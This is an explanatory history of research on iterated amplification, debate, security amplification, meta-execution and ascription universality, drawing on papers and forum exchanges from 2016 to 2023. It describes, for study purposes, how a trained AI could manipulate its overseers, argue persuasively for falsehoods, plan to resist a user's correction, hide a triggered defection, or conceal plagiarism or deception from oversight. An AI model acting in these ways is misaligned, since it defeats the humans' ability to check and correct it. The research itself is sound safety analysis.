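# Builder-breaker reasoning applied to iterated amplification and debate

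## Iterated amplification, debate and the practice of looking for failure stories

Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals for training AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge alone. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and other researchers at the AI company OpenAI published papers on both in 2018. Both schemes break a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to judge and use AI systems to do the rest. From 2016 on, the designers and some outside critics looked for ways the schemes could fail. They wrote out concrete sequences of events in which developers follow the plan and still end up with a dangerous or useless system.

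A model learns from a training signal, which is a label, score or reward that marks one output as better than another. A program can compute this signal for a game of Go by counting points, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs or driving a car by showing the right behaviour or rating what the model did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these jobs, or tell whether a finished plan is any good by looking at it. Economic growth over several years might show whether a policy worked, but a model would learn very slowly from feedback that late.

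Developers in that position often train on a stand-in that they can measure. For example, user-reported satisfaction may track long-term benefit to society fairly well until a capable model starts to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues warned that the model may then keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. People who reward answers they cannot check are rewarding answers that look good to them, and the gap between looking good and being good grows as the questions get harder.

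### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, the person training a model gets help from that model. For example, suppose a traveller wants to know which of eight places is best for a holiday in February, but can compare only two places at a time.

The model's first answers are random, so the traveller starts alone with questions small enough to need no help, such as whether to visit Alaska or Bali. The developers train the model to imitate these choices until it compares two places about as well as the traveller does. The traveller then takes questions about four places and splits each one up, which is called decomposition. One copy of the model picks the better of the first two places, another picks the better of the last two, and the traveller compares the winners. The developers then train the model to imitate this small team's answers, so that it learns to choose among four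 places quickly, without the traveller or sub-questions. This step is called distillation. To answer the original question about eight places, two copies of the new model each choose among four, and the traveller compares the two winners. Each further round doubles the number of places. Ten rounds would cover 1,024 places, and the traveller would never make more than one comparison per question.

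Real questions are messier. Even comparing Alaska with Bali involves weather, fares and passports, and somebody has to decide how much each matters. Christiano and colleagues relied on this point. Such questions have no outside measure of a good answer, so the person conveys the goal only by choosing sub-questions and combining the replies. The hope is that the model learns what the person wants as it becomes competent.

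In the paper's notation, H is the person, X is the model, and Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) is the team made of H and several copies of X. X learns to predict the team's answers. Because the team contains copies of X, it improves as X improves, so X's training target keeps changing. The method depends on the team staying somewhat better than a single copy of X. If the team does no better than X alone, X can't improve by learning to predict its answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the same loop more compactly under the name "imitative amplification". It defines Amp(M) as a person answering a question with access to a model M, and M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M).

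Human time is expensive, so the 2018 implementation economised on it with four processes running side by side:

1. H answers sampled questions with X's help, and the system records each sub-question H asks and each final answer H gives.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict those decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place in the team and produces many more pairs of questions and answers.
4. X learns from those pairs.

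H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far less data than learning to solve the whole task.

If the loop ran for ever and every distillation were perfect, the limit would be a structure that researchers call HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It consists of a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Choosing among 1,024 holiday places would take 1,023 copies of the traveller, each making one comparison. Nobody could build HCH, but it is a useful idealisation because it separates faults in HCH itself, which better training of the model won't fix, from faults in the training.

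A trained model need not work like this team internally. The decomposition only generates training data, so X may reach the same answers in a quite different way. Christiano and colleagues considered this freedom important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than solving the problem as a whole. A scheme that forced the model to work piece by piece might not be competitive, meaning that the aligned system would cost much more or perform much worse than the unaligned system it was supposed to replace.

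Christiano and colleagues first tried the method in small experiments on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one that saw the true answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of decomposition, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled answers. These results are decent evidence that the loop can be stable and efficient. But a hand-written program stood in for the person, so the experiments did not test whether people can decompose interesting questions, as the researchers pointed out.

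Iterated amplification mainly assumes that a person can divide a piece of a task into smaller pieces and do the smallest ones unaided. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains this in plain language with the example of defending a computer network. A person might split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks could interact. One of the smallest pieces would be deciding whether a single line of a log file is suspicious.

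### Debate

Debate grew out of the effort to understand amplification. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game between two models. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A judge, either a person or a weaker model standing in for one, decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each model is trained to win as often as it can.

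"AI safety via debate" uses the choice of a holiday as an example. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater expects that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and gives up. The judge's confidence along the way doesn't count, because at each stage the judge may not have known the next consideration. A debater also can't switch proposals. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

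The judge in this story sees only one line of argument about Alaska and Bali, not a full list of their merits. Irving and colleagues pictured all the possible points and counterpoints as a tree, with a single debate following one path through it. If both debaters are strong and each picks its best line, the path is evidence about the whole tree. They compared this to Go, where a novice who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end and see who won. After training, developers can skip the debate and use a model's opening answer, because the model has learned to open with answers that would survive a challenge.

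Debate depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Otherwise, the same training produces debaters who are skilled at persuasion whether or not what they say is true. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They were encouraged by an analogy with complexity theory, in which perfect debaters let a limited judge settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone.

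They also ran one experiment, with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. In those games the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. Without that requirement, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, and the paper says debate needs evidence that can't be misreported, since nobody can usefully argue over a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. The experiment therefore tests selective use of true evidence, but doesn't show what happens when the dispute is over long chains of reasoning in ordinary language.

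### What the two schemes have in common

Amplification and debate both replace a judgement that no person can make with smaller judgements that a person supposedly can. In amplification, the person chooses the sub-questions and independent copies of the model answer them, whereas in debate, opposing models with a stake in the outcome choose which points to examine. Debate therefore has an advantage when finding the sub-question that matters is beyond human ability, because the opposing model can look for it. Debate also needs fewer levels of sub-questions. For example, a judge who can compare two holidays needs only two rounds of debate to find the best in a list of any length, because if one model names a holiday and its opponent knows a better one, the opponent will name it. Amplification needs another level each time the list doubles.

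Irving and colleagues thought debate and amplification relied on similar assumptions about people. Debate works only if lying is harder than arguing against a lie, and amplification, in its basic form, works only if lying is harder than questioning a lie, with a person asking the questions. Both methods have a serious problem when a question can't be split into steps a person can judge. They also have one when a person reliably misjudges a step, because the mistake carries into every answer built on that step.

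### Builder-breaker reasoning

Builder-breaker reasoning is a way of looking for such problems before anyone has a powerful system to test. The builder proposes a training method in enough detail to work out what would happen if developers used it. The breaker replies with a failure story, which is a specific, consistent sequence of events in which the method yields a system that is dangerously misaligned or uncompetitive. The story has to be plausible, meaning roughly that nothing known about the world rules it out, but the breaker doesn't have to show that it is likely. One such story is enough to reject the proposal as it stands. The builder can then change the method or argue that the story is inconsistent.

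The 2018 debate paper contains a short example of builder-breaker reasoning. Suppose both debaters learn to be honest, and on the way learn to expose lies. Once neither of them lies, the skill of exposing lies goes unused and fades. One debater then returns to lying and wins for a while. A possible repair is to have each debater also play against opponents from other stages of training, though Irving and colleagues noted that this isn't guaranteed to work. They knew of no theory ruling out such cycles, but they weren't predicting them. People outside the field often read failure stories as forecasts, a confusion that the later forum post *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* addresses.

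The name dates from the end of 2021, when Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described their research as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who constructs a counterexample. They were studying how to get a model to report what it knows about events that its cameras don't show. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had founded, published the report and recommended it as the clearest way to understand ARC's research methodology. The name applies only in hindsight to arguments about amplification and debate from 2016 to 2020, but the practice is older than the name, and *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* likens it to the ordinary method of philosophy. One commenter on that post objected that the practice leads researchers to treat one speculative danger after another as settled, until they are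 exploring a small and contorted corner of the possible solutions. The post's author replied that the builder is always free to contest a story.

Three failure stories were central to the argument over amplification and debate. In the first, an input manipulates the person at the centre of the scheme, and a group built from copies of that person's judgement can be manipulated too. In the second, a model learns something from its data that no team of people could work out by dividing up the question, so its overseers can't check that knowledge or reliably get the model to report it. In the third, a debater defends a false conclusion with an argument so long and tangled that neither side can find the flawed step.

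## Security amplification: can a group be harder to manipulate than its members? (2016 to 2018)

The manipulation story starts from the observation that the right input can make almost anyone judge surprisingly badly. The input might be a trick, a threat, a strange thought experiment, or a bug in the software that collects the person's answers. Christiano described the problem in October 2016 and compared people to complicated computer systems, which typically have many undiscovered security holes.

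In ordinary life, people seldom encounter the inputs that provoke their worst reactions, but training makes this more likely, even if nobody intends an attack. A model that imitates a person competently will copy the person's bad reactions along with the good ones. A training process that searches hard for whatever wins the person's approval will also tend to find inputs that trigger the bad ones. In iterated amplification, every copy of the model on the team then has the same weakness.

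### Why more copies do not help

Amplification has many copies available, so they can outvote a copy that fails at random. Christiano imagined that on one day in every million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If three copies of him have such days independently and act only when at least two agree, the chance of a disaster on a given day falls to about three in a trillion. Christiano called this reliability amplification and thought it was probably possible, as long as each copy starts out reliable enough.

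A vote among ten copies of Christiano would not protect against a clever argument for sabotage, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade them all. He used "attack" to mean any situation that consistently makes an agent stop cooperating. Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of its members.

Christiano defined the task as using many copies of an agent A, which answers in about a second, to build a team A⁺, which may take a day to answer but is significantly more secure. He measured an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, meaning roughly that it fails to do even approximately what people want. He preferred this measure to the share of inputs that are bad, because bad inputs that take an exponential amount of work to find will not turn up in practice.

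Developers would then distil A⁺ into a fast model and repeat the process. Each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack, but it doesn't have to make the agents smarter. Doubling the difficulty each round would make an attack about a million times harder after twenty rounds, while adding the original difficulty each round would make it only 21 times harder, which is little use against a determined search for attacks.

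Even if security amplification worked completely, some vulnerabilities would remain. It removes only the weaknesses that came from the person, and machine learning adds others. It also can't protect an overseer from the model the overseer is training, because distillation already requires an overseer who understands what that model is doing.

### Whether alignment needs this much security

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and independent researcher, became the most persistent critic of this part of Christiano's work. In a 2016 exchange, he said he hoped that controlling AI would not require robustness to adversarial inputs, meaning inputs chosen to cause a failure. Christiano replied that the requirement could be limited, because a sufficiently powerful adversary can always get in somehow, for example by breaking into the building. He would be content with a system that withstood any adversary no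 smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce.

Dai didn't see how the limit made the task easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove that it is secure, but nobody knows how to state "no smarter than the best available AI" precisely enough to use it in a proof. The other is to find the holes before the adversary does, and defenders can't expect to find every hole that a slightly smarter adversary could find.

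Christiano's main candidate at that point was adversarial training, in which a "red team" searches for inputs that cause failures and developers train the model on what the team finds. Dai objected that any red team has particular abilities and will miss vulnerabilities that take different abilities to find. A person also has to teach the red team which outcomes count as catastrophic, and there are bound to be catastrophes that a person can't recognise.

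Christiano said he had nothing close to a solution, but he thought security amplification was a plausible approach. If it worked, it would overcome Dai's objection, because it aims to fix weaknesses without anyone identifying them.

In a later exchange, Dai suggested that developers might avoid the problem by searching less aggressively. An overseer who knows the situation can decide how many options to consider and which to avoid, whereas a training algorithm searches blindly. Christiano agreed that developers might keep a model close to imitation of a person, though he thought the available methods were tricky. He worried more that a system would not be competitive if it gave up picking the highest-rated of many possible actions, which is a good way to make decisions. He also thought that amplification itself optimises, since it multiplies the optimising that each person does. For both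 reasons, he thought the vulnerabilities had to be fixed anyway.

### Meta-execution

Christiano proposed meta-execution, a form of decomposition in which no single agent sees the whole input or the whole chain of reasoning. Its basic unit is a message, which consists of some text plus pointers to other messages or to agents. An agent can use a pointer to refer to something, or pass the pointer on, without looking at what it points to.

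Suppose the traveller from the holiday example receives a long, possibly manipulative letter that recommends Bali. In meta-execution, no copy of the traveller reads the whole letter. The first copy sees only a question such as "What should I do about the letter [blue]?", where [blue] is a pointer. It might ask a second copy whether anything in [blue] bears on the weather in February. The second copy might find that [blue] is a list of paragraphs, each behind its own pointer, and hand them out to further copies. The copies answer with messages, which may also contain pointers.

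An agent in this system can open a pointer, create a new agent, send a message to an agent and see its reply, or finish by sending its own reply. The first agent gets a budget, for example a billion operations. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one operation, and an agent that asks for help must give the helper part of its budget. Nothing changes once it exists, so when an agent answers a question, the system keeps the original agent, which doesn't remember the question, alongside a new version that does. Christiano chose this arrangement so that each agent needs to know only what an accurate and helpful reply would be. If agents could alter shared memory, they would also need rules about who may change what.

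Most agents therefore never see the attacker's words directly. What they see depends partly on the input and partly on how other agents chose to process it, and those agents are trying not to create anything dangerous. The hope was that an attacker would have to work harder to get past them.

### Three test cases

Christiano tried the idea on three hypothetical weaknesses. He was looking for what he called an obstruction, a kind of weakness that doesn't become much harder to exploit after a round of amplification. He described the discussion as informal and said he couldn't argue convincingly that meta-execution would deal with any of the three.

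Suppose the agent fails whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire", or even thinks of them. It doesn't know which phrase is dangerous, so it can't avoid it. Meta-execution could split a sentence containing the phrase into single words and give each word to a separate copy of the agent. Other copies could then build up the meaning from pointers, such as "the assertion that [x] does not have property [y]". The system might understand the sentence without any copy reading it.

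The copies still have to write messages to each other, and an attacker might cause one of them to write the phrase itself. Christiano suggested that the copies word their messages partly at random, so that an attacker couldn't reliably make them produce an unusual phrase. Voting could then handle the rare cases in which one appeared by chance. He excluded common phrases, because an agent that fails whenever it reads the words "one more" was never secure enough to start with.

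Repeated rounds would spread out the work of taking every message apart word by word, which sounds like far too much work for one round. The first round might split a thousand-word message into sentences, and later rounds might split those sentences into words.

Suppose the agent judges arguments made by people fairly well, but a much more intelligent system could construct an argument that convinces it of almost anything. Splitting up the words doesn't help here, because some agent eventually has to decide whether the argument is good. In meta-execution, the agents would have to make that decision abstractly too. One agent would ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], then review the list of answers without reading the argument itself.

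If the agent is still wrongly convinced, either one of the steps contained something manipulative, in which case another round can break that step down further, or the agent misjudged whether such a list of steps should convince anyone. The second possibility led Christiano to a potential obstruction. An attacker might find an argument that convinces the agent, still convinces it when it reviews how it was convinced, and continues to convince it at every further level of review. Attacking the system would then be no harder than finding that argument, however many rounds the developers ran.

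Christiano didn't know what to make of this. He found it very hard to construct a plausible example, and he suspected that an argument that survives every level of review is convincing for reasons the person would endorse. This reply is weak because a person can endorse every step of a review and still reach a false conclusion, which is all an attacker needs. Christiano himself allowed that a plainly wrong argument might be convincing in this way.

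Some judgements can't be broken down. A person may react immediately to a question that takes twenty seconds to read, and be unable to say where the reaction came from. Most such reactions may be sound, but an attacker could steer the discussion towards one that isn't. Christiano's example was a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and answer irrationally.

He proposed several precautions. The system could ask the question in many randomly varied forms, look at the pattern of reactions to similar cases, check in the abstract for reasons to distrust this particular intuition, and treat a strong reaction as one piece of evidence among others. If a reaction survived all of that, he wrote, it was no longer clear why it should count as a weakness. This repeats the earlier argument and has the same problem.

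He thought the biggest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all while preserving alignment. Even if it did, he expected it would be hard to tell whether it made the system more or less secure. But people could play the part of the agents, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for powerful AI to find out whether arguments can be judged this way.

### The argument from complexity

In a later post Christiano tried to explain why splitting questions up should help in general. Suppose every question has a measurable complexity, and a group can answer any question above some level k<sub>0</sub> by breaking it into simpler ones, while questions below that level are too simple to divide. Let k<sub>A</sub> be the complexity of the simplest question that works as an attack on one person. If k<sub>A</sub> is greater than k<sub>0</sub>, the group can break every dangerous question into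 pieces that are too simple to be dangerous. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a person. A group made of such groups should be harder still to attack.

To define complexity, Christiano imagined that somebody had asked him to choose a question at random. He might type random characters, or think of an event in his life and ask about it, or use any other method that wasn't actively malicious. Half the time he would choose a random question, imagine answering it, and take one of the sub-questions that came up. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this procedure produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

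k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the chance that the question comes up. A question with a complexity of 10 bits comes up about once in a thousand tries.

A sub-question Q′, such as "When did this event happen?", can come up under different questions, such as whether the event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a result of the Spanish flu. Let Q<sub>1</sub>, Q<sub>2</sub> and so on be all the questions that lead to Q′, each with N sub-questions. Half the time, the procedure picks a sub-question of a random question. If that question is one of the Q<sub>i</sub>, the chance of picking Q′ is one in N. So µ(Q′) is at least the sum of all the µ(Q<sub>i</sub>) divided by 2N.

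If no single Q<sub>i</sub> accounts for more than 1/(2N) of that sum, then Q′ is at least as likely as any of the questions that lead to it, and strictly simpler once the procedure's other ways of producing Q′ are counted. With 16 sub-questions per question, 1/(2N) is 1/32, so somebody who sees only the sub-question must not have a better than 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. Each sub-question therefore has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original, because 2<sup>5</sup> is 32.

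The argument also bears on Dai's worry about adversaries who are smarter than the defenders. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 100 million questions can each have a probability of at least one in 100 million. If every input is broken down into these questions, a smarter attacker has no more options at the bottom level than a less capable one, and people could in principle check all the questions in advance.

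Christiano estimated how much checking was practical. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds, for 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about two million. He suspected that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people choosing questions at random. On those figures, ten people could find as many attacks in a year as would turn up in 20 million to two billion random questions. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10<sup>8</sup> random questions would contain no attack on a careful and well-briefed overseer. He felt "pretty unsafe" at 10<sup>30</sup>, and didn't know where in between the attacks would start. That would put the simplest attack between about 27 and 100 bits.

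Christiano made clear that much of this is guesswork. He was sure that µ was not the right definition and expected somebody to find a better one. The 5-bit condition follows from the definition, but he didn't show that useful ways of splitting questions satisfy it, and a very specific sub-question could easily give away the question it came from. His confidence in 10<sup>8</sup> questions was an intuition about a search he proposed but didn't report carrying out. The argument also depends on cooperative agents behaving cooperatively as a group, which he regarded as an open problem.

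### Translation and the impoverished overseer

The argument assumes that people can break their tasks down. Dai's counterexample was translation. Someone who has learned French from thousands of phrases knows a great deal that they can't put into words, and they can use it only by reading a sentence and seeing what English comes to mind. If no translator sees the whole sentence, most of that knowledge goes unused.

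Christiano accepted the example and proposed to break such tasks down anyway. The translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the system might know no French and be able to recommend only consulting a dictionary. In effect, he wrote, the scheme replaces the original person with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common questions. A giant table of that person's answers to those questions would work equally well. A billion is ten times the number of questions he felt safe about, but far below the number he felt unsafe about.

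Christiano thought the loss might be acceptable if enough impoverished overseers working together could still reason their way to any level of sophistication, an idea he later developed into a formal property called universality. Such a group could learn French from books or ask a human translator. But translators and readers of books can both be manipulated, so the group would have to weigh the value of outside information against the risk. He claimed only that this might separate the problem from that of training the system.

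Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that the loss would go well beyond French. The system is supposed to be corrigible, meaning honest and cooperative with its overseers and open to their correction. It gets this quality from the person at its centre. Dai found that to help someone, he would build up a picture of that person, use it to interpret their request, and then balance the request against their values and the need to keep them in control. He couldn't explain how he did most of this. An overseer who saw only small fragments would lose these abilities along with the ability to translate, and would take requests too literally and often fail to notice that a sentence had two meanings.

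Dai argued that learning the missing skills from outside wouldn't solve the problem. If the system shows people large pieces of a problem, it may manipulate them and then learn from their corrupted answers, but it won't learn what it needs by showing them small pieces.

Part of the disagreement was about what corrigibility means. Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and said it would be a failure of corrigibility only if the AI hid the hack to stop the user from correcting it. He hoped the small core of questions would produce a system that never worked against its user and got better at understanding people with each round, though he didn't expect it to be good at this from the start. Dai then added a note to his post saying he had been using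 the word differently.

The clarification makes the objection less severe, but a system that never resists correction still has to be useful. One participant in the discussion described a trade-off in which showing overseers more information can make them more competent but may also make them easier to attack. He didn't know whether any amount of information would leave them both competent and safe enough. He suggested that experts could spend a long time preparing the overseer for each question in the core, since the number of questions would be limited.

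Dai answered that people who follow such detailed instructions on tiny inputs are just "human transistors" carrying out an algorithm, and that developers might as well program the algorithm into a computer. Christiano saw two reasons not to. If the algorithm worked but was hopelessly slow, amplification could train a fast model to approximate it, and even on small inputs, a person's responses are much richer than anything a programmer could write by hand. He called Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his own best guess about how amplification could work.

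Dai also doubted that the scheme could be both safe and competitive, because a system that breaks tasks down finely enough to be safe will do worse than a rival that handles them whole. Christiano answered by narrowing the goal to matching particular training methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. He treated copying human skills that are closely tied to human weaknesses as a separate problem, and didn't promise a clean solution to it. This answer is consistent, but it drops a goal that many readers had thought was part of the proposal.

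Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained of a general pattern of this kind in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He wrote that Christiano's replies would answer the question at hand but seemed to make other difficulties worse, and that he couldn't see any single version of the scheme in which everything worked at once. Meta-execution fits the complaint well, because smaller pieces make each agent harder to manipulate but also leave it knowing less. Nobody had shown that any size of piece was both small enough for security and large enough for competence.

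### When every agent behaves and the system does not

Other objections were that the system as a whole might be unsafe even if each agent was safe. In 2018 a commenter pointed out that meta-execution appears to be Turing complete, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation a computer can. For example, one pointer could hold the contents of a computer's memory and another could track the current position in it. An attacker might then send an input that is really a program, and the agents might run it one harmless-looking step at a time. The system would produce whatever output the attacker wanted, even though no agent had been manipulated.

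The commenter conceded that a framework can be Turing complete without every system built in it being so. A designer could try to build a set of agents that never run programs hidden in their inputs. But computer systems often become Turing complete by accident. In an attack called return-oriented programming, an attacker who can't add code to a program strings together fragments already in it, which is often enough to compute anything. The commenter expected the same of any set of agents flexible enough to answer general questions.

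The commenter credited William Saunders, another participant, with the further point that hiding information from each agent may make matters worse if developers accept that the system will be Turing complete and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find. An agent that sees one instruction at a time will have trouble noticing that the instructions add up to an attack.

I find this the most damaging of the objections, because it turns the method's main protection into a weakness.

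Dai had a related worry that people who break tasks into sub-tasks will make the same kinds of mistakes as programmers, because the work is a lot like programming. Security amplification was never meant to remove those mistakes.

Christiano had raised a similar problem in his argument from complexity. A group need not be corrigible even if all its members are, and he saw two ways it could go wrong. Ideas and habits spread between agents, and the ones that spread best survive. In a large enough group, such a pattern might also become powerful and start to pursue its own ends. He thought that applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups would probably deal with this, but he found the subject confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

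The other danger comes from innocent-looking sub-questions. Suppose one agent asks, "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. It passes the description on and asks, "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The description will be imperfect, and a plan that maximises it may include preventing the user from interfering, because a correction would lower the score. The agents have then produced a plan to resist the user, even though each answered its question honestly.

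In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano suggested asking instead what to do given that the description is only a best guess about the user's values. An agent that answers this question has a reason to check with the user. An agent that asks for the fastest way to make toast should also ask about the drawbacks of each method. Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do to stay corrigible. He also wrote that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", and that amplification would not automatically preserve alignment. The person at the centre therefore needs both good sense and an understanding of which kinds of question lead to trouble. Christiano thought this understanding would take theoretical progress that nobody had yet made.

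### How the proposal faded

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal, writing that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He gave no reason in the note, though either the loss of knowledge in the translation example or the possibility of running an attacker's program would be a serious one.

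Some years later, a reader asked why people rarely discussed security amplification and meta-execution any more. A search of the forum LessWrong had turned up one passing mention in three years. The reader wondered whether researchers no longer thought the problem important, had run out of ideas, or were too few to pursue all the proposed approaches. One person replied that the proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents, which wouldn't necessarily behave well as a whole. Christiano had the same worry about groups. It may explain why that person lost interest, but it doesn't establish why the field did.

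*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, raised the underlying problem again in another form. It argued that most alignment proposals use helper models to train or check a main model, and will fail if the main model learns to exploit its helpers. It rated the risk of exploitation as "high" in debate, where the main model has a strong incentive to exploit the helper that judges it, and as low to medium in ordinary imitation learning, where the incentive is weaker. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. They also concern weaknesses that machine learning itself introduces, which security amplification would not have removed even if it had worked.

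## Universality and inaccessible information: what a team of people cannot find out (2019 to 2020)

Even if developers solved the manipulation problem, so that a team of people could safely break any question into smaller ones, the team might still lack information that the model it supervises has learned. The team then couldn't tell when the model used that information against people.

Christiano called closing this gap "informed oversight". For example, a model that writes fiction might get a high score for a story copied from an obscure book. The overseer may be cleverer than the model but can't search every book, and so rewards the plagiarism.

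Ordinary training can create such a gap. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's parameters in many small steps to improve the network's score. After enough steps, the network may contain useful patterns that nobody put there. Overseers who study the same data may not find those patterns through explicit reasoning.

Developers could try to train the model to explain its actions. Christiano had raised the possibility of rewarding it for the overseer's rating of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, pointed out that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. For example, a model that plagiarized a story would get a lower rating if it named the book it copied from, so an honest explanation increases its total reward only when the bonus for informativeness is larger than the drop in rating.

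### Defining universality

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define what a good enough overseer would have to know. He called the property ascription universality. A question-answering system has this property, roughly, if it knows everything that anyone could reasonably say a comparable computation believes. He chose the awkward name partly to mark the definition as preliminary.

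Let A be the overseer, such as HCH or a debate, and let C be the computation whose knowledge it has to match, such as the model under supervision. People can easily find out what A believes by asking it. Asking wouldn't work if A lied or spoke only Spanish, but developers can choose an A that answers honestly in a language they understand.

C may not answer questions, so observers have to infer its beliefs. They might assume that a chess program is trying to win, and conclude from its moves that it thinks a certain line of play favours black. They could also look at what a program's output depends on. If it prints 1 for the number 101, and would have printed 0 if 101 were not prime, in some sense it knows that 101 is prime.

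Christiano wanted the overseer to keep up with the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C, and he didn't try to pick out one correct method. "Reasonable" here means roughly that the method doesn't do the hard work itself. He called this the most informal step in the definition.

The next step is to define what makes one set of beliefs better informed than another. The definition cannot require greater accuracy about every quantity, because even learning a true fact moves some estimates in the wrong direction. For example, a traveller who learns that February falls in Bali's rainy season will expect rain on a day that turns out to be dry. Christiano therefore defined the comparison from the standpoint of an observer, such as a developer deciding whether to trust the overseer.

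Write 𝔼[X] for the observer's best estimate of a quantity X, 𝔼¹[X] for the overseer's estimate, and 𝔼²[X] for the estimate ascribed to C. The overseer's beliefs dominate those of C if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

𝔼[X|Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X]|Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Φ is any simple piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, with a technical restriction meant to avoid paradoxes of self-reference. The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning that information. The right side is what the observer then expects the overseer's estimate to be. If the two sides are always equal, the observer always defers to the overseer.

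For example, let X be 1 if a bridge will collapse and 0 if it won't. The observer learns that the overseer's estimate of the chance of collapse is about 70% and the model's estimate is about 20%. Under dominance, the observer's estimate should also be about 70%. If the model's lower estimate changed the observer's, the observer must think the model has information the overseer missed.

No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, because someone could always build a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore let the overseer, A[C], grow with the computation C. He wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, and hoped that, for some constant k, a system like HCH with a budget of kn could dominate one with a budget of n. The family of overseers A[C] is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C] dominates all the beliefs that a reasonable method would ascribe to C.

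Such an overseer would solve much of the informed oversight problem. Suppose the reward for each action is the overseer's estimate of how good the action is, and the model always takes the action with the higher reward. If the model chooses one action over another, the overseer must think the chosen action is better. The developers defer to the overseer even when they know what the model believes, so they must think so too.

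Training can't guarantee that the model will keep choosing this way in new situations. For example, it might behave well until it sees that somebody has factored a certain enormous number, and then act against its users. During training, the model may have no plan to do this, in which case the overseer has nothing to find.

### What the definition leaves out

Dominance depends on the observer's judgement. An observer who finds a bad argument convincing may defer to an overseer who was convinced by the same argument. Christiano accepted that the definition couldn't guarantee a good outcome, but he wanted it to remove the reason for expecting a bad one. If the model designed a computer with a working hidden backdoor, A[C] should know about it. The model might still win by luck, for example by acting on an assumption that the overseer thought was silly but that turned out to be true.

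The definition is also too strict, because it requires the overseer to know everything the observer knows, even a random number the observer has just thought of. This is a problem for the "impoverished overseer" of security amplification, who lacks much of what ordinary people know. Developers could judge that overseer from the standpoint of an observer who knows equally little, but a reader asked why anyone should trust the result.

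Christiano replied with an analogy. If someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI system to behave well, the system might still cause a chemical accident that a chemist would have foreseen, but Christiano thought its developers should be fairly happy. He also called the problem an artefact of a deficient definition that he expected to change.

*Nuances with ascription universality*, by Evan Hubinger, discusses a version that compares a system with itself, requiring the beliefs it states to contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. Christiano thought this was probably the better approach in the long run. However, this version could also miss deception. A search for ways to deceive people might take place during training and leave only its results in the network, like entries in a table. Nobody would say that a table has beliefs, so the finished network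 could pass as honest. Developers would therefore have to apply the test to the whole training process.

### Ideal and practical overseers

Christiano asked separately whether people could ever understand everything a model knows and whether anyone could build a system that achieves this. In the idealised case, every search is perfect, so debaters always find the best argument, for instance, and the overseer depends only on how complex C is. In the practical case, searches are limited, but the overseer can use C itself as a hint. Debaters might share the model's parameters and internal activity throughout its training, or refer to individual examples in its data.

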